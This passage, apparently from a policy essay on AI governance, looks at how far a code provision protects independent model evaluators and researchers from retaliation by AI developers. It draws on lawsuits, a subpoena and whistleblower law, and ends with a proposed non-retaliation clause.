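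On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He found that X had not alleged the technological harm the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, and that it was really seeking damages for what the group had published. He also struck X's state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP law. X appealed.

The five conditions would probably not have protected the group. It didn't follow a disclosure procedure before publishing. X could also have argued that calling on advertisers to leave was a threat, though publishing criticism is different from demanding something in return for silence. The group won because the law protects speech without requiring advance notice to the company. A researcher who misses one of a developer's conditions may therefore still have a good defence.

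#### OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (October 9, 2026). Measure 3.5 wouldn't have helped them, because employees aren't independent external evaluators. Their protection would have to come from employment or whistleblower law.

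### Reprisals that are neither legal nor technical

A developer can punish a critic without suing her or restricting her account, but Measure 3.5 covers only "legal or technical" retaliation. The code's guidance on employees also covers acts such as demotion and negative evaluations, so a developer could argue that the drafters deliberately gave evaluators less protection.

Refusing future access is the hardest case. Ending an evaluator's access early or slowing her account down because of her findings is clearly technical retaliation. If the developer rejects her next application, she has lost nothing she already had, and the developer can say that it found enough other evaluators. She could reply that refusing access is as much a technical measure as ending it. Her case would be strongest if she had met the same published criteria the year before and the developer had since accepted less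 qualified people.

The promise probably doesn't prevent a developer from declining to renew a researcher's consulting contract. A developer needs no reason to stop buying someone's services, and a researcher who depends on the income may not count as independent. The risk of losing the contract can still deter criticism, particularly at a small testing organisation with few possible clients.

Public disparagement isn't covered either, and a complete ban on it would be a mistake because developers should be free to argue that a study used an old model or scored the answers badly. If a developer falsely states that the researcher stole data, her remedy is defamation law.

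It can also be hard to tell whether legal pressure is retaliation. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Calvin, who was campaigning for California's AI safety bill, said OpenAI wanted his private messages about it and was trying to intimidate critics. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoena as a way to find out who was funding Encode. Calvin wasn't testing a model, but a researcher who received a similar subpoena would face legal costs even if nobody had sued or threatened to sue her.

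The Whistleblower Directive shows that a law can cover quieter reprisals. Its examples of retaliation include blacklisting, ending a contract for services early, and damaging someone's reputation. A developer could cover most of these gaps in its own policy:

> We will not refuse, shorten or reduce your access, decline to renew an agreement, or seek your private records because of what you tested or published under this policy. If we reject your application, we will give our reasons in writing. We may dispute your findings in public.
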